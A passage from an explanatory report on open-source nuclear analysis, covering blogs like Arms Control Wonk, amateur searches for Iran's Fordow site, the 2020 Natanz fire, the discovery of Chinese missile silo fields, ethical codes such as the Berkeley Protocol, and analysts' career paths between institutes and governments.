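As with the new building at Yongbyon, a second group's agreement adds little if it relies on the same kind of pictures. The group may also have reproduced only the first group's observations and not the conclusion drawn from them. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, examined three Iranian sites after the American strikes of June 2025. He saw no replacements for the transformers destroyed at Natanz, and debris still blocking a road at Isfahan. He concluded that the strikes had effectively halted enrichment and uranium processing at these sites.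 Another group with the same images could confirm the missing transformers and the debris, but it would have no better view of the underground halls.

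## Blogs, social media and amateur analysts, since 2004

Rival groups can check a finding only if they hear about it and have somewhere to reply, and academic journals are slow to provide either. In 2004 Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in China's nuclear forces, started Arms Control Wonk, a blog where experts could argue about a new photograph on the day it came out.

### A blog with expert readers

On the blog Arms Control Wonk, Jeffrey Lewis wrote informally, often made crude jokes and admitted when he was guessing. The archive of his posts, *Jeffrey Lewis*, includes early notes about a broken news feed and one offering readers the IAEA's latest safeguards report on Iran. Readers also sent him material, including a picture of two Chinese missile submarines at a dock. In the blog's *More on the Iran NIE* (2007), he brought in James Acton of King's College London to help cover a new American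 intelligence assessment.

In April 2008 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, toured Natanz, and his office released almost fifty photographs. Some showed him holding part of a new centrifuge, the IR-2. In *IR-2s on Display*, Lewis (2008) estimated the part's length from the president's height. Ahmadinejad was reportedly 163 centimetres tall, and the part looked about a third of his height, or roughly 54 centimetres. David Albright had described the IR-2 as about 50 centimetres long. Lewis was less sure about another object, which he thought might be a bellows, a flexible section of a rotor. He noted that Albright believed Iran had stopped using bellows, and asked readers for comments.

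Most of them discussed the parts, but Geoffrey Forden, an arms expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that the table also held an Iranian flag. He suggested that Iran had released such revealing pictures to advertise its ability to make the components itself. The flag was better evidence that Iran wanted people to believe this than that Iran had made the parts. According to Arms Control Wonk's *More on the Ahmadinejad Visit to Natanz* (2008), the *New York Times* quoted Forden and another commenter in its story, and Lewis helped write captions for the newspaper's slide show.

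The blog later added a podcast, and its contributors kept disputing other people's work on the site. In August 2023 Lewis and seven co-authors published a list of errors in an analysis of a North Korean missile by Ted Postol, a retired MIT physicist. Readers could compare the two arguments without waiting for either to go through peer review.

### Google Earth and the tunnels near Qom

People who couldn't afford commercial satellite images could start with Google Earth. Dorfman recounts that Melissa Hanham of CNS taught herself to use it when the centre had no money for commercial images. On her first serious attempt, she spotted a missile on a launch pad in North Korea.

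People outside the research centres could also search for nuclear sites. On 25 September 2009 the American, British and French leaders accused Iran of concealing an enrichment plant, which American officials placed inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Ogle Earth (2009), a blog about satellite maps, began searching for it that day or soon after. Google Earth had a layer showing the outline of each picture in DigitalGlobe's archive. The blogger reasoned that an isolated picture, outside the usual long strips, was probably a special order from someone interested in that spot. Two areas near Qom had several such pictures. One was a missile test site away from any mountain, and the other was a mountain northwest of the city with two parallel roads leading into it, which he proposed as a strong candidate.

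A reader then found a small satellite picture on an Italian newspaper's website and matched it to a hillside roughly 20 kilometres farther east. The picture was a copy of an image that the Institute for Science and International Security had commissioned. The Institute's *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) listed both places as possibilities. Its newer images showed a lot of construction at the eastern site since Google Earth's 2005 picture, but little change at the western one. The blogger switched to the eastern site in Ogle Earth's *Iran nuclear site candidate satellite images from 2009* (2009), calling his opinion "inexpert".

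Lewis was still cautious, writing in Arms Control Wonk's *Qom Enrichment Facility Roundup* (2009) that "we're just guessing" until Washington, Tehran or Vienna confirmed the location. Inspectors visited the eastern site, now known as Fordow, that October. The amateurs had searched quickly and explained their reasoning openly, but recent commercial images did more to settle the question than the number of people looking. The blogger's method first led him to the wrong mountain, and it also depended on which areas earlier customers had chosen to photograph by satellite.

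Twitter made these exchanges faster. An analyst could post part of a photograph and ask where it was taken, and a stranger who recognised the hills or could read a sign might answer within minutes. Dorfman describes Lewis and Hanham responding on Twitter to events "with lightning speed". Reporters followed the same conversations, so a guess could reach a newspaper before anyone had checked it.

### Who takes part, and why

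In a 2019 article for Defense One, the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 17 major groups or players tracking illicit nuclear activities. They included professors, students, journalists, companies, former officials and political opposition groups. One hobbyist, the Tennessee coin dealer Jacob Bogle, had made one of the most detailed maps of North Korea. Some trackers wanted profit or served a political cause, and others wanted to protect the United States or reduce nuclear danger. Zegart thought nearly all of them had an obsessive interest in nuclear secrets.

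A mixed group of people has skills that a small institute may lack, but it also includes people with reasons to mislead. In 2015 the exile group that had announced Natanz in 2002 claimed that a company was hiding a nuclear facility in the basement of its Tehran office. Lewis's team showed in less than a week that the evidence was false. The company made identity cards and other secure documents, and a picture of a lead door, supposedly from the basement, came from a commercial website. Satellite images showed no construction at the relevant time, and a three-dimensional model showed that the building was too small for the necessary equipment. The team also used social media and a location app to find a visitor to the office, who said that the company regularly brought in foreign contractors. It would be unlikely to do that if it were hiding a nuclear plant there.

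Zegart also worries about honest mistakes. A dry stream bed can look like a tunnel from above, and amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site. False claims can force intelligence agencies to spend time as "verifiers of last resort". Good analysis is also risky because it can show a government what to hide. Dave Schmerler of CNS measured a North Korean nuclear device in a photograph by comparing it with objects in the room. The next warhead photograph was taken in an otherwise empty room, though nobody knows whether his work was the reason.

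Zegart thinks outside analysts help on balance, partly because officials can get opinions from people beyond the small circle with security clearances. But she is mainly concerned with what this means for American intelligence agencies, and a reader in Tehran might reasonably consider some of the benefits she describes harmful.

### The fire at Natanz, July 2020

An American weather satellite detected a fire at Natanz at about 2 a.m. on 2 July 2020. Later that day, Iran's atomic energy organisation announced an "incident" at an industrial shed under construction and released a photograph of a brick building with scorch marks and a damaged roof. A door appeared to have come off its hinges, which suggested an explosion as well as a fire.

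Fabian Hinz, then a researcher at CNS, compared the photograph with satellite images and an Iranian state television programme about a new centrifuge plant. The building in the photograph matched the plant, which stood in the northwest corner of the complex, where the satellite had detected heat. The satellite's pixels were hundreds of metres wide, so the heat could narrow the search to part of the complex but not to one building.

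Albright reached the same conclusion from his institute's earlier work, which had followed the building's construction in satellite images and included a published report on it. Both men told the Associated Press that day what the building was. The "shed" was the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center, which had opened in 2018 to assemble advanced centrifuges. Three days later, an Iranian spokesman acknowledged that the building was for advanced centrifuges and that the damage was considerable.

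Hinz and Albright could respond within hours because they already had a record of the site. Iran's announcement was misleading, but outsiders could correct it using details in Iran's photograph. The pictures did not show the cause, which Iran later said was sabotage.

### A student finds the silos at Yumen

According to Core Memory, Decker Eveleth was an undergraduate at Reed College in Oregon when he found what looked like 120 missile silos in the Chinese desert. He had been a fellow at CNS and had worked with Lewis on a list of the bases and units in China's missile force.

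The clue he used came from another analyst, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen had seen a military exercise in a short film on Chinese state television and traced it to a large training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, where China was building new silos under temporary shelters. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, explains that some of these were inflatable domes like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter. They protected the work from the weather and hid it from satellites, but their distinctive shape made other sites easier to find.

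Eveleth looked for the same shelters in Planet's images of northwestern China and found them near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth's *Chinese ICBM Silos* reports that the sites stood about 3 kilometres apart across some 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometres). Planet's pixels were 3 metres wide, so a shelter about 70 metres long covered around 23 pixels, enough to show its shape. A typical high-resolution image covered only 30 square miles, so an analyst would have needed at least 24 to cover the field, even after learning where it was.

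There was other evidence besides the shelters. At some sites, workers had begun a circular pit before covering it. Trenches, probably for communications cables, linked groups of ten sites to what might be underground launch control centres. Construction had started in March 2020, though most of it came after February 2021. Lewis and Eveleth had at first told people that it all began after February 2021, but they corrected this when they published.

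The *Washington Post* broke the story on 30 June 2021. In *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos*, Warrick (2021) put the number of sites at 119 and quoted Lewis's view that China probably planned a "shell game", moving a small number of missiles among many silos. In the 1970s the United States considered a similar plan to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying them all. Lewis and Eveleth said in their joint post that Eveleth was neutral on whether China was planning a shell game.

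Matt Korda, also of the Federation of American Scientists, searched outward from Yumen and found another silo field near Hami, 380 kilometres to the northwest. The Federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* describes domes over at least 14 sites and cleared ground at another 19. The grid's outline suggested room for about 110 silos. A US Air Force research institute then publicised a field near Ordos, where the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports at least 29 silos under construction.

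| Site | Who made it public | First published | Early estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | Eveleth and Lewis | 30 June 2021 | About 120 silos |
| Hami | Korda and Kristensen | 26 July 2021 | About 110 silos |
| Ordos | China Aerospace Studies Institute, US Air Force | August 2021 | At least 29 silos |

### Silos or wind turbines?

Chinese commentators dismissed the report. Hu Xijin, editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that Lewis might have "blurted the nonsense out" without understanding the missile he was discussing, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China building a vast network of nuclear missile silos?*. Others suggested the sites were foundations for wind turbines. The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied the silos.

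The suggestion that the sites were wind farms was reasonable at first, because wind farms also have regularly spaced foundations in open country and China was building many of them. SpaceNews described a study of radar images that found turbines going up near the silo fields. Critics also argued that the sites were too close together for silos. *The mirage of China's offensive nuclear strategy* (Pearls and Irritations, 2023), for example, gives 10 kilometres as the usual minimum distance. Lewis and Eveleth had noticed that the layout was unusual for China, and thought it fitted a shell game, in which a few missiles are moved among many silos.

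Sharper images removed most of the grounds for thinking the sites were wind farms. In late 2021 the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* compared them with a Chinese wind farm that had a similar pattern. The turbines stood much closer together than the suspected silos, and the new images showed that their foundations were much smaller and had no domes. Kristensen and his colleagues had found no other group of inflatable domes on this scale in China. They agreed that turbines might stand between the silos, as they do near some American ones.

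Workers had also removed more than 40 shelters by then, including at least 29 at Yumen. This exposed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with small buildings beside them and access roads wide enough for long missile trucks to turn. The features matched those at Jilantai, where earlier images had shown a deep hole six metres wide inside a shallower one and, later, what appeared to be crews loading a missile. They were much stronger evidence of a connection between the sites than the matching domes, because they showed what the domes had been covering.

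### What went into the silos

Analysts could not tell from the number of silos how many missiles China would buy. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that Chinese intercontinental missiles could then carry about 185 warheads. One single-warhead missile in each of the 230 silos at Yumen and Hami would raise the total to 415, and three warheads on each new missile would raise it to more than 870. If most silos stayed empty, the total would hardly change.

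US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, linked to the *New York Times* story on Hami and said that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along" (Press TV, 2021). In 2024 the Pentagon reported that China had loaded at least some of the silos. In its December 2025 report, it put the number of loaded silos at more than 100 across the three fields, which could hold up to 320 missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

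Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon estimates China's stockpile at the low 600s through 2024 and more than 1,000 by 2030. These figures support the claim that the sites are missile silos, though they come from a rival government and nobody independent has inspected the fields. Early on, Lewis and Eveleth thought the silos were probably for the DF-41, a newer missile that can carry several warheads, but the Pentagon believes that China has loaded missiles of the older DF-31 class. A field that is one-third full could be part of a shell game or simply unfinished.

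### How well the network catches mistakes

An earlier and larger public claim about China was badly wrong. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official teaching at Georgetown University, and his students studied the tunnels China had built for its missile force and suggested that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most estimates were in the low hundreds.

The tunnels were real, but their length did not show how many warheads were inside. Kristensen and others pointed out that China had not made enough bomb material for such an arsenal. At 4 kilograms of plutonium each, 3,000 warheads would need 12 tonnes, while independent estimates of China's stock were around 2 tonnes. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists examined the Chinese sources behind the high figure and traced it to unreliable internet posts from the 1990s. Other analysts had debunked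 the claim within weeks, but by then it had made national headlines. Zegart says it led to congressional hearings and made officials spend time rechecking estimates that were correct.

This kind of checking works best when the evidence is public and the question is narrow, such as which building burned at Natanz. Many people can compare the same features, and one of them may have the missing photograph. It works less well for questions such as how many warheads a country has, because critics need knowledge of reactors or archives that few people following an argument on Twitter have. A correction also may not reach everyone who believed the original claim. The wind-turbine explanation was still appearing in print in 2023, almost two years after the shelters came off.

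Analysts can also share an assumption without noticing it. Eveleth and Korda both looked for domes because Kristensen had found domes at Jilantai. Domes were a good guide, but a search for them will miss any silos China builds under something else. For this reason, the Federation warned its readers about confirmation bias and said there might be relevant sites nobody had spotted.

Analysts can make the front page by being the first to post a secret missile field, but usually not by patiently showing that a suspicious building is a warehouse. Korda, who is largely self-taught like most of his colleagues, fears that careless analysis could help spread disinformation. But slower work can be very accurate. In 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris used budget documents and other public records to estimate the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads, just before the government announced that it was 5,113.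 They must have been partly lucky to come so close, but their estimate rested on years of records that other people could check.

### After Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The company ended free access to the data feeds that many researchers used, made it harder to read conversations without an account, and began paying some users based on how much attention their posts attracted. Many nuclear analysts moved at least part of their discussion elsewhere.

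In 2026 Arms Control Wonk invited readers to follow it by email, news feed, Patreon and Bluesky (a social network similar to the old Twitter), but not on X. By then Lewis, now at Stanford, had written more than 2,000 posts for the blog. He also used Bluesky to share other people's work, including a Substack article about Soviet nuclear experiments. Eveleth, now an analyst at the research organisation CNA, keeps his own blog with an email list.

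Some analysts still use X. In July 2026, The War Zone's *Mysterious rectangle silos emerge at sprawling Chinese missile test base*, a story about unusual new construction at Jilantai, included an analyst's X post. Because the conversation is spread over several services, a reader who sees a claim on X may never see the correction on Bluesky, and newcomers have to look in more places for people who could correct their mistakes.

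## Shared methods and ethical standards, since 2014

Like nuclear analysts, people investigating wars matched photographs to satellite images and argued about them on Twitter. The best-known group using these techniques is Bellingcat, a collective of researchers and citizen journalists that became prominent after 2014. It has investigated chemical attacks in Syria, the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, and the poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation, has studied how the two fields converged. Its report *Feeling the Burden* (2022) notes that the Associated Press, the BBC and the *New York Times* all set up teams that work in similar ways. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many more newsrooms adopted these methods, according to Nieman Reports' *Open-Source Journalism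 in a Wired World*.

### Bellingcat and the flashcards

In May 2021 Bellingcat reported that American soldiers who guarded nuclear weapons in Europe had put secret security information on public flashcard websites. Its methods were much the same as those a nuclear analyst would have used. AFP's *Nuclear flash cards* (2021) reports that Bellingcat found the cards by searching online for publicly known terms connected with nuclear weapons. According to Futurism, Bellingcat then compared the cards with other reporting and with pictures that soldiers had posted themselves.

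Many of the cards had been public for years and came down only after NATO and the US military heard about them, according to NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App*. By asking the military for comment, Bellingcat gave it a chance to remove the cards. That limited the harm, although anyone who had already copied the cards still had them. The finding concerned American weapons, which is unusual in a field that critics accuse of a "selective gaze" at America's rivals.

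Conflict investigation and nuclear analysis differ most in what the results are for. Conflict investigators often hope for a criminal conviction, so their evidence has to link a particular person or unit to a particular act, and a defence lawyer will look for weaknesses in it. Nuclear analysts usually want to inform policy. An estimate that a plant could make one to three bombs' worth of uranium a year may be very useful to a diplomat, even though no criminal court could convict anyone on it. Conflict investigators also rely more on videos filmed by witnesses, who can be endangered if the videos are published. One journalist told the Stanley Center about leaving out a video of a missile strike because viewers could have worked out which window it was filmed from.

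Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes specialised ethical frameworks for open-source research as fairly new. Its two examples are the Berkeley Protocol, which came from human rights work, and *The Gray Spectrum*, which came from nuclear analysis.

### The Berkeley Protocol

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a guide for people investigating war crimes and human rights abuses. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it after more than 150 consultations with experts and released an advance version in 2020. It covers principles and procedures rather than particular software, because software changes quickly. The *Protocol* acknowledges that it may demand more than journalists and campaigners are used to.

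Five of its requirements matter most for comparison with nuclear work:

- Documentation: investigators record each step, from finding an item to reporting on it, along with the tools they used. They should expect someone to question their methods, possibly in court.
- Preservation: they save material before its owner or the website deletes it, and keep it usable for years.
- Chain of custody: they keep a record of who has held an item and for how long, the definition that Mehandru and Koenig, in *ICTs, Social Media, & the Future of Human Rights*, use.
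- Verification: they trace an item to its original source where possible, judge how reliable that source is, and test several explanations instead of favouring one.
- Security: they protect their files from theft and tampering, and avoid leaving traces online that would reveal who is looking.

The Protocol also tells investigators to collect only the data they need, because a large store of personal data endangers the people it describes.

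Suppose an anonymous account posts a photograph of long metal cylinders on a lorry outside a factory. An analyst thinks the cylinders are centrifuge casings and the factory is an undeclared facility. She could post the photograph that afternoon beside a satellite image of the factory. Following the Protocol would take longer but add several things.

| Requirement | What she would do | What it would add |
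|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Save the original file, the page around it and the time she found it | The evidence survives if the account disappears |
| Chain of custody | Log everyone who handles the file, and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file | Others can check that nobody has edited it since she saved it |
| Verification | Look for earlier copies, match the building to satellite images, and consider other uses for the cylinders | Readers learn whether the picture shows this factory, and what else the cylinders might be |
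| Security | Search from a connection that does not identify her institute | The factory's owners are less likely to notice her interest and clear the yard |
| Documentation | Keep notes on every search, including those that found nothing | A rival group can repeat the work and see what she left out |

The record would start only when she saved the file, so it could not show whether someone had faked the photograph before then. It also could not show what the cylinders were for. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the picture is genuine and shows this factory, and 60 percent sure that, if so, the cylinders are centrifuge parts. Her confidence that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent. Careful verification might raise the first figure to 99 percent, but that would raise the result only to 59 percent. To raise it much further, someone would have to measure the cylinders and test the metal.

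The gain is larger when the picture itself is false. In 2015, for example, a picture supposedly showed a lead door under a Tehran office. Jeffrey Lewis's team exposed it as false with the kind of check the Protocol calls for.

Nuclear analysts also have less use for evidence that meets a court's standards, because there is seldom a court to take it to. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* notes that no body of nuclear law is comparable to international criminal and human rights law. It considers whether states could amend the statute of the International Criminal Court to criminalise nuclear weapons. In 2009, Mexico proposed that the statute list the use or threatened use of nuclear weapons as a war crime. That amendment would not cover a secret enrichment plant, which is a matter for the IAEA's Board.

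### What the Stanley Center found

In July 2019 the Stanley Center and Open Nuclear Network, a new research group, held a workshop in Boulder, Colorado, for nuclear analysts, journalists and people from satellite image companies. The Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum* (2020) describes how the participants learned a ten-step method for making ethical decisions and tried it on dilemmas their colleagues had faced. When the organisers asked them to rate the ethical guidance available to them, they overwhelmingly answered that they knew of none. Most said they regularly considered the ethics of their work and made sound decisions. But they were judging themselves, and people who attend an ethics workshop probably think about ethics more than most.

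One of the dilemmas arose in March 2011, two days after a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. An analyst obtained a satellite image showing that the damage was much worse than the official evacuation zone implied, and she thought she might be the only person who had it. Publishing it could have helped residents protect themselves, but it could also have caused panic and hindered rescuers. With four hours to decide, she sent it privately to contacts in several governments and non-governmental organisations. This got the information to people who could act on it, but left residents dependent on what those people chose to tell them.

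For *Feeling the Burden*, the Stanley Center and the Ethical Journalism Network, a coalition of journalists' groups, interviewed 20 analysts and 8 journalists for about 45 minutes each in June and July 2020. The analysts overwhelmingly said they did not use any ethical framework. The journalists seemed better prepared, especially those at large newspapers with staff who specialise in ethics. Most interviewees had colleagues or outside experts review their work before publication, but the reviewers mainly checked for accuracy and legal risk.

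Some interviewees answered questions about ethics by describing how carefully they checked their facts. The Stanley Center warns that this replaces a hard question with an easier one, since an accurate report can still do harm. The warning is useful, although the study cannot show how often such harm occurs. The interviewers changed some of the stories to protect people's identities, and partly fictionalised others.

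### When an accurate report can do harm

One interviewee saw in satellite images what looked like a large, undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear work. Officials clearly wanted the analyst to wait, perhaps because they were negotiating for inspectors to visit. The analyst published anyway, and inspectors did get in. They might have got in sooner without the publicity, so their visit doesn't show that publishing was the right choice. Another analyst, tracking a terrorist group in Africa, accidentally found an American and allied military operation. A contact asked the analyst to keep quiet about it, and the analyst agreed.

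Publishing the location of a secret plant could also help someone bomb it. A government capable of the attack usually has better images already, so publicity may matter more because it makes an attack easier to justify. In a non-nuclear case from the interviews, journalists used cockpit recordings to show that Russian aircraft had struck hospitals in Syria, and one of the hospitals was then bombed again. The journalists' report cannot have revealed the hospital's location, since the attackers had already hit it, but it did not protect the hospital either. Russia later withdrew from a UN system meant to protect such places from attack.

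A more common risk is that a country will hide an activity better once it learns what gave it away. Intelligence officers call such a visible feature a "signature", and the domes over China's missile silos are an example. An agency that notices a signature tries to keep it secret for as long as possible, but independent analysts want to publish it because readers cannot judge a conclusion without knowing how the analyst reached it. Some interviewees asked intelligence contacts before revealing a sensitive method, but this seemed uncommon, and secrecy rules limit what the contacts can say in reply. Asking also gives one government, usually the analyst's own, some influence over what the public learns.

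Weapons design poses a similar problem. When North Korea released photographs of a silver ball that it said was a nuclear warhead, Melissa Hanham estimated the ball's size and studied the wires on its surface. She explains in *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* that she withheld her measurements partly because they might help someone design a weapon. ("OSINT" stands for open-source intelligence.) She also worried about making North Korean propaganda more credible. Another analyst feared that pointing out a flaw in a North Korean missile might help the country's engineers fix it.

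Analysts who withhold a finding often expect a competitor to publish it. Several interviewees felt that if someone was going to reveal a site, it might as well be them. If five groups have the same image and each independently has a 20 percent chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, even though each group would probably keep quiet. A shared standard could help, but only if all five groups followed it.

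There are also good reasons to publish. The organisers of the Princeton workshop on societal verification argue that withholding information to protect private diplomacy sacrifices democratic rights and leaves decisions to a few guardians. The analyst who hesitated to show the damage from Iran's 2020 missile attack on American bases had an image that might have pushed an American president towards war, but that also suggested his administration was playing down the attack.

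### Open Nuclear Network's practice

Open Nuclear Network began as a program of the One Earth Future Foundation to reduce the risk that a country uses nuclear weapons because of an error or misunderstanding. Hanham was its deputy director when it adopted its *Code Of Ethics* (2020). Staff may collect only open-source information. Before publication, colleagues review each analysis and, where appropriate, form a "red team" to argue against it. Staff face no penalty for being wrong at this stage, which should make them more willing to suggest and criticise ideas. They must also correct published mistakes promptly and prominently.

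Under the code, analysts should avoid publishing information that escalates a conflict, and the director has the final say in difficult cases. This rule is stricter than a requirement to be accurate, but applying it means predicting how governments will react. It could also keep true but uncomfortable findings from being published, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

The code is, in its own words, "not a set of rules", although the organisation said in 2019 that it would make following a code a condition of employment. In 2022 its staff and the Stanley Center proposed a wider code for both non-governmental groups and official verification bodies. Laderman, Xu and colleagues submitted the proposal to the IAEA's safeguards symposium in *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (2022).

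### Should this become a profession?

Participants in Boulder suggested going further and discussed a membership organisation that could expel people who broke its code, an ombudsman to investigate complaints, and a network of analysts who would review one another's work. Funders could favour applicants with ethical training, which would give employers a reason to provide it. The Stanley Center argues that better practice would strengthen trust in the whole field, since one analyst's lapse affects how people see the others. The Princeton organisers add that a more formal profession might get government money more easily. Analysts who want independence from governments may not see that as an advantage.

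Opponents fear that a code would be used to keep people out. Much of the field is self-taught, and some of Feeling the Burden's interviewees worried that formal rules would create gatekeepers. Membership rules might have deterred Jacob Bogle, the coin dealer who mapped North Korea. Hanham noted that most analysts are in North America and Europe, so a code written by the existing institutes could impose their practices on everyone else. The Princeton organisers also report the view that varied motives and methods lead to discoveries that a uniform profession would miss.

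Past mistakes give some support to both sides. A credentials requirement would have admitted Phillip Karber, the former Pentagon official behind the claim of 3,000 Chinese warheads, but a review by a plutonium specialist might have stopped the claim before it reached the newspapers. This supports reviewing work before publication, which does not require licensing analysts. However, review takes time, and reporters sometimes want a comment within minutes. The Stanley Center acknowledges that there is little evidence that ethical codes improve behaviour, so codes alone may achieve little.

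### Standards in 2026

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published the final version of its guide, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), two years after the advance text. Use of the guide is voluntary. The International Criminal Court has its own technical requirements for digital evidence, including a chronological chain of custody, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*. The Stanley Center's *OSINT Ethics Workbook 2022* (2022) is for individuals, including freelancers with no employer to advise them.

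| Standard | Whom it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OHCHR's Berkeley Protocol | Investigators who choose to follow it | Nobody directly, but a court may give less weight to badly handled evidence |
| International Criminal Court's technical protocol | People submitting digital evidence to the court | The court |
| Open Nuclear Network's code | Its own staff | Its management |
| Code proposed by Laderman and colleagues | Organisations that adopt it | Each organisation, for its own staff |
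| Stanley Center's workbook | Anyone who uses it | Nobody |

Some newcomers now learn ethics in courses, such as a 2026 bootcamp that FAS ran with the Stanley Center. But nobody licenses nuclear analysts, and no ombudsman or membership body appeared to have authority over the field as of late 2026. An employer can dismiss an analyst, and a satellite company can stop selling images to one, but a freelancer who publishes a reckless claim based on free images answers mainly to critics and the law.

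## Training and careers between institutes, governments and the IAEA

Nuclear analysis requires no licence or particular degree, and most analysts learn from colleagues on the job. Many work for governments, weapons laboratories or the IAEA, which together employ far more specialists than the independent institutes. Some analysts move between these employers and the institutes more than once.

### From official work to the institutes

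Four well-known independent analysts started in official posts:

| Analyst | Official work | Later work outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Olli Heinonen | 27 years at the IAEA, the last five as head of safeguards | Harvard, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Stimson Center |
| Robert Kelley | American weapons laboratories, and two periods directing IAEA inspections in Iraq | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute |
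| Frank Pabian | Satellite image analysis at Livermore and Los Alamos, and IAEA chief inspector in Iraq from 1996 to 1998 | 38 North and Stanford |
| Joel Wit | State Department adviser on North Korea | 38 North |

The IAEA normally limits professional staff to about seven years of service, though it makes exceptions, as it did for Heinonen. Sarah Laderman held a junior post there in open-source information, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Sarah Laderman*. She then joined Open Nuclear Network and became the lead author of the ethics code proposed to the IAEA's 2022 symposium.

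The armed forces also train image analysts, which a small institute could hardly afford to do. Allison Puccioni's résumé (Puccioni, 2015) says that she analysed pictures from U-2 spy planes and Predator drones for the US Army during the Balkan wars. She took a master's degree in Monterey and later studied commercial images for the defence publisher Jane's. CSIS's *Douglas Comstock* describes a similar path, from the Navy and the Defense Intelligence Agency to satellite image analysis at a think tank.

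### From the institutes to official work

The institutes train more people than they can employ. In 2009 CNS had about 50 graduate assistants and 40 full-time specialists. If assistants stay two years and specialists stay ten, about 25 assistants leave each year but only about four specialist jobs open up. Even if CNS filled all of those jobs with its former assistants, about five out of six would have to find work elsewhere.

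A common next step is a year at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal and works to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Middlebury Institute (2018) reported that one to three of its Monterey graduates win the agency's paid fellowship in a typical year. Four members of the class of 2017 won it, but one turned it down for a job in the Treasury's sanctions office.

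The fellowship publishes better career figures than any of the institutes. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program Annual Report*, 333 people applied for the class of 2024–2025, which had 65 fellows from 37 universities. About 70 percent of the class took jobs tied to national security, and more than half of the class joined the Energy Department, its laboratories or its contractors. The laboratory puts the figure for all alumni at about 85 percent. The fellowship had more than 850 alumni by May 2026, according to the laboratory's *PNNL Boosts National Security Careers for Three Decades* (2026).

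However, these figures provide little information about the independent institutes. Many fellows work on American weapons, including one who supported the intercontinental missile teams and another who worked on plans to make plutonium cores. The laboratory also counts only the jobs people took straight after the fellowship, so its figures don't show how many later returned to independent work.

The figures for Monterey are less specific. Middlebury Institute's *Master of Arts in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies* reports that 95 percent of graduates were working or studying within a year, but the degree also covers terrorism and financial crime. The institute's *Alumni Career Profiles* lists employers including the IAEA, Livermore and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but also eBay, PlayStation and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. It doesn't give the number of graduates at each.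 Warburg writes in *Four Institute Graduates Awarded Fellowships with Nuclear Agency* that "many" alumni work at the IAEA, but gives no number. The evidence is therefore mostly anecdotal. It shows that people move from institutes to governments and the IAEA, but not what share of them do.

The Scoville Fellowship places recent graduates with peace and security groups in Washington. Its directory is a useful check on success stories because it also includes people who left the field. *For Scoville Fellows* lists a former fellow at the Arms Control Association who is a contractor at the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, and another who holds an Energy Department chair at the National Defense University. A former fellow at the Federation of American Scientists teaches political science, and one from CSIS went to law school.

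The United States also pays for recent graduates to work at the IAEA. *Career Progression of Junior Professional Officers*, by Pepper, Carbonaro and colleagues, counts more than 25 such posts in the safeguards department since 2005. The posts last one or two years, and some involve collecting and analysing open-source information. They are few for a department with hundreds of staff, but they give beginners access to work that outsiders never see.

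Decker Eveleth found the Yumen silos before starting his master's degree in Monterey, according to the Middlebury Institute. He finished the degree in 2024 and joined CNA, a government contractor that runs a research centre for the US Navy. His work there includes remote sensing and the nuclear forces of American adversaries, according to CNA's *Decker Eveleth*. He continued his public work after the move. In September 2024 Reuters reported that he had found a probable launch site for a new Russian nuclear-powered missile, and that Jeffrey Lewis agreed with him after studying the images.

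Lewis worked in the Pentagon's policy office early in his career. According to CISAC (2026), he sat on the International Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who advise the secretary of state, from 2022 to 2025. He kept his academic job while serving on the board.

People also move into international organisations and foreign governments. Yukiya Amano was a diplomat-in-residence at CNS before he became head of the IAEA in 2009, according to the Monterey Institute's *Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency Speaks to MIIS Nonproliferation Students* (2010). Shingu, who graduated from Monterey in 2013, handles nonproliferation agreements at Japan's foreign ministry. Her classmate Gabiden Laumulin joined Kazakhstan's foreign ministry and in 2023 briefly presided over a preparatory meeting for the NPT's review conference.

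### What people take with them

Official work can teach technical skills that are hard to learn from books. Someone who has walked through an enrichment plant knows how much space the machines need and what equipment stands outside. But this experience doesn't guarantee the right answer. Heinonen's doubts about Kangson drew on this kind of knowledge and now look mistaken.

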